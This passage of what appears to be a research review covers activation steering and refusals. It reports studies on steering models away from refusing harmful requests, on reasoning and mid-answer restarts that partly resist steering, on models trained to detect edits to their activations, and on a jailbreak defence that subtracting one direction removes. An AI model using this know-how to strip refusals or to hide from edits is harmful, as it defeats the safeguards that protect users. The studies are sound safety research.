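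If an old vector stops working after further training, the model may have become harder to steer, or its refusal direction may have changed. For example, if the direction was (1, 0) before training and is (0, 1) afterwards, adding (1, 0) no longer has an effect, but adding (0, 1) works as well as the old vector did before. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tests for this by steering each trained model twice, once with the vector from before the training and once with a newly computed one. The two vectors gave fairly similar results in most cases, so a changed direction usually didn't explain why some models were harder to steer than others. Defences that have been tested only against an old vector should also be tested against a newly computed one.

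The effects of training also differ between model families. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that steering for traits such as humour and sycophancy seemed to lose more of its effect in the final chat version of OLMo-3 than in that of Apertus-8B. Vectors computed early in the training of the base models still worked on both chat models. These results concern character traits, not refusals, but they are a reason to doubt that chat training makes every model harder to steer.

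### Reasoning written before the answer

A reasoning model uses its chain of thought when writing its answer. Information about whether to refuse can therefore reach the answer through both the activations that a steering vector changes and the text the model has already written.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused without steering and tested each under four conditions. In the first, they kept the reasoning the model had written without steering, and steered it away from refusing while it rewrote only the answer. In the second, they steered it with the reasoning removed. In the third, they steered it while it wrote new reasoning. In the fourth, they gave it that new reasoning and switched the steering off.

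| Reasoning | Steering | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 0% |
| Original, kept | On | 39–43% |
| Removed | On | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | On | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering, then reused | Off | 48% |

The range in the second row comes from two versions of the refusal direction, one taken at the end of the request and one at the end of the reasoning. All steered figures are for the layer that worked best.

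A toy score shows how the two sources could combine. Suppose the model refuses whenever its score is above 2. The request and the original reasoning each add 3, and steering subtracts 2. With the original reasoning, the score is 4 and the model still refuses. Without it, the score is 1 and the model answers. If reasoning written under steering replaces the original and subtracts 1, the score is 0. With that replacement but no steering, the score is 2, right at the threshold. A success rate of 48% would put the average request roughly there.

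Yang and colleagues interpret the rise from 39% to 70% as evidence that the original reasoning restores the refusal signal that steering removes. That is plausible, but they don't report how often the model answered without reasoning or steering. A model that always reasons first may refuse less reliably when it can't, which could account for some of the 70%.

They also conclude that reasoning makes such models more robust to edits of the activations alone. This is true of reasoning the model wrote before the edit, but when the shift was present from the start, the reasoning changed along with the answer, and steering succeeded about as often as in ordinary chat models. The protection seems to come from the written record of the model's earlier judgement, which the edit leaves unchanged, so the experiment gives little reason to expect reasoning models to resist steering in general.

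In some examples, the researchers saw ethical objections in the original reasoning that were missing from the steered version, but they did not test whether those objections caused the refusals. On 50 responses labelled by hand, the judge correctly identified 84% of refusals and 88% of compliant answers. Matching refusal phrases found only 36% of the refusals. The study covers a single model with 8 billion parameters.

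Evidence from another behaviour, honesty, doesn't fit a simple rule that reasoning makes models harder to steer. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) steered honesty in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released both an ordinary chat version and a reasoning version at several stages of training. On the study's measure of steering success, the chat version fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.3 at the end of training. The reasoning version fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after preference training but finished at 6.4, the highest score of any stage. All of these scores are low, so the ranking could be fragile.

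### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Some models recover from a bad start even without producing reasoning first. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes models that drift off topic under steering, stop with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and return to the question while the steering continues.

The researchers asked five models 38 ordinary questions that began with "explain how". As each model answered, they added a vector for an unrelated topic, taken from a sparse autoencoder. For each vector, they set the strength so that first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model then looked for places where the answer explicitly started again and scored each attempt.

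In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second still included an irrelevant law of optics, so the steering still had some effect.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers given without steering included a restart, which shows that steering caused the restarts. The largest model recovered most often, but with so few models the researchers could not tell whether its size, design or training was the reason.

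To look for a cause inside the model, they compared its activations when answers were paired with the right questions and when the same answers were shuffled. They found 26 features whose activity rose or fell when the answer didn't match the question. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, although three-quarters of the restarts happened without them.

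Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so a restart doesn't require the model to detect interference with its activations. The researchers copied the beginnings of steered, off-topic answers into the unsteered model and let it continue. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in a matched comparison (2–3%). About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. The steering vector seems mainly to hinder a good recovery.

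The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain. In 447 recovered answers, the text after the correction scored 54.5 for relevance while steering continued. When the researchers instead gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length, its continuation scored 30.4, and with no opening it scored 8.7. Having relevant text already in the answer therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something the model does internally.

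Instructions can make recovery more common. When prompted to stop and return to the topic if it strayed, Llama-3.3-70B restarted 31.7% of its answers and recovered in 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but those restarts were no more likely to succeed.

The researchers steered topics, not refusals, and leave safety-related steering as an open question, so their result may not transfer to refusals. An answer about body positions is off topic for a question about probability, but a compliant answer to a harmful request is on topic, so a model would have to react to the harm in its own text to recover. The tendency to restart could also work against a developer who steers a model for safety, because a restart may cancel a useful shift as easily as a harmful one.

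### Detecting an edit without resisting it

A model might resist steering if it could detect changes to its activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to detect such changes. In some training examples, they added a concept vector to the activations at one token of the prompt, and the model had to report the addition and name the concept. In others, they added random noise or no vector, so that the model also learned when to report nothing.

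The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training and named the right concept for 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the models raised a false alarm on clean prompts. Detection depended heavily on a vector's direction. Gemma 2 9B detected vectors with a high cosine similarity to those built by the training method, but almost never detected vectors of the same length built from principal components. The models had learned to recognise a certain family of vectors rather than interference in general.

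Detection training made the models easier to steer. On 150 factual questions, the experimenters used vectors that pushed each model towards a particular wrong answer. All five models tested gave that answer more often after the training, with increases ranging from 4 points in Qwen 2.5 7B to 25 in Gemma 2 9B. Part of the increase arose because the trained models stayed fluent at high steering strengths, while the original models often produced garbled text, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer.

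The experimenters also tested Qwen 2.5 32B on 100 harmful requests. Before any steering, the version fine-tuned to detect steering complied with 23%, compared with 1% for the original. When they steered both versions towards compliance, the gap grew to 32 to 36 points. About two-thirds of that gap existed before steering, so general damage from the fine-tuning is the most likely main cause. Other studies have found that even light fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A control model fine-tuned for as long on an unrelated task would show whether learning to detect steering adds to that damage.

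Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the model did not resist because training did not reward it for correcting its answer when it detected an edit. In Gemma 2 9B, later layers gradually turned vectors for many different concepts towards one shared direction, which the model used to report that it had detected an edit. The original vector still affected its output. Training a model to answer correctly despite the vector might produce resistance, but they did not try this.

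### A defence that can be subtracted

A model can also become very robust to hostile prompts but not to steering. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, fine-tuned five reasoning models so that a disguised harmful request would produce the same activations as the same request stated plainly.

The two versions of a request usually share no wording, but the same chat-template markers follow both. The method runs the original model on the plain request and saves its activations at these markers, about six tokens. It then trains the new model on the disguised request and penalises the squared distance between its activations at the markers and the saved ones, at every layer. A second penalty keeps activations on harmless prompts close to their original values. The training needs no example answers, and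 for jailbreaks it used about 100 pairs of requests.

On disguised requests prepared in advance, the attack success rate was at most 4% in four of the five models. The researchers also trained a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded almost every time against the undefended models, but almost never against three of the models trained for consistency. Training the models to reproduce safe answers to disguised requests worked less reliably against these attackers. Results were weaker for instructions hidden inside a document or other data, where neither kind of training was effective in Gemma-4-E4B.

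The trained models could also refuse when their reasoning favored complying. Shah and colleagues filled in a model's chain of thought with compliant reasoning from the undefended model and let it write only the answer. Models trained on activations continued to refuse, while those trained on answers often complied. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, compliant reasoning alone had led an ordinary reasoning model to answer 48% of requests. How much a model's reasoning controls its refusals therefore depends on its training.

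The defence still takes a simple form, one direction per layer, which the researchers found by averaging the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared markers. Adding these directions to the original Qwen3-8B's activations made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting them from the trained version's activations removed the defence. At the greatest strength they tried, the original model refused almost all the jailbreaks and the trained one complied with most. False refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero at moderate strengths and rose to about 21% at the greatest. The other models showed the same pattern less strongly.

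The training objective makes this less surprising. Suppose the plain request gives the activation (5, 1) and two disguised versions give (1, 2) and (0, 2). To match it, training has to shift the disguised ones by (4, −1) and (5, −1), which are nearly the same. If most disguises shift activations in a similar way, the easiest correction is to shift them all back by a similar amount, and subtracting the average shift then undoes most of the correction. Ball and colleagues had already found that subtracting the average change made by a type of jailbreak could restore refusals in models without this training.

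The method still protects a hosted model, because users can send it only text. For open-weight models, Shah and colleagues' own steering test shows that resisting prompts, even those from an attacker trained against the model, is no evidence that a model will resist edits.
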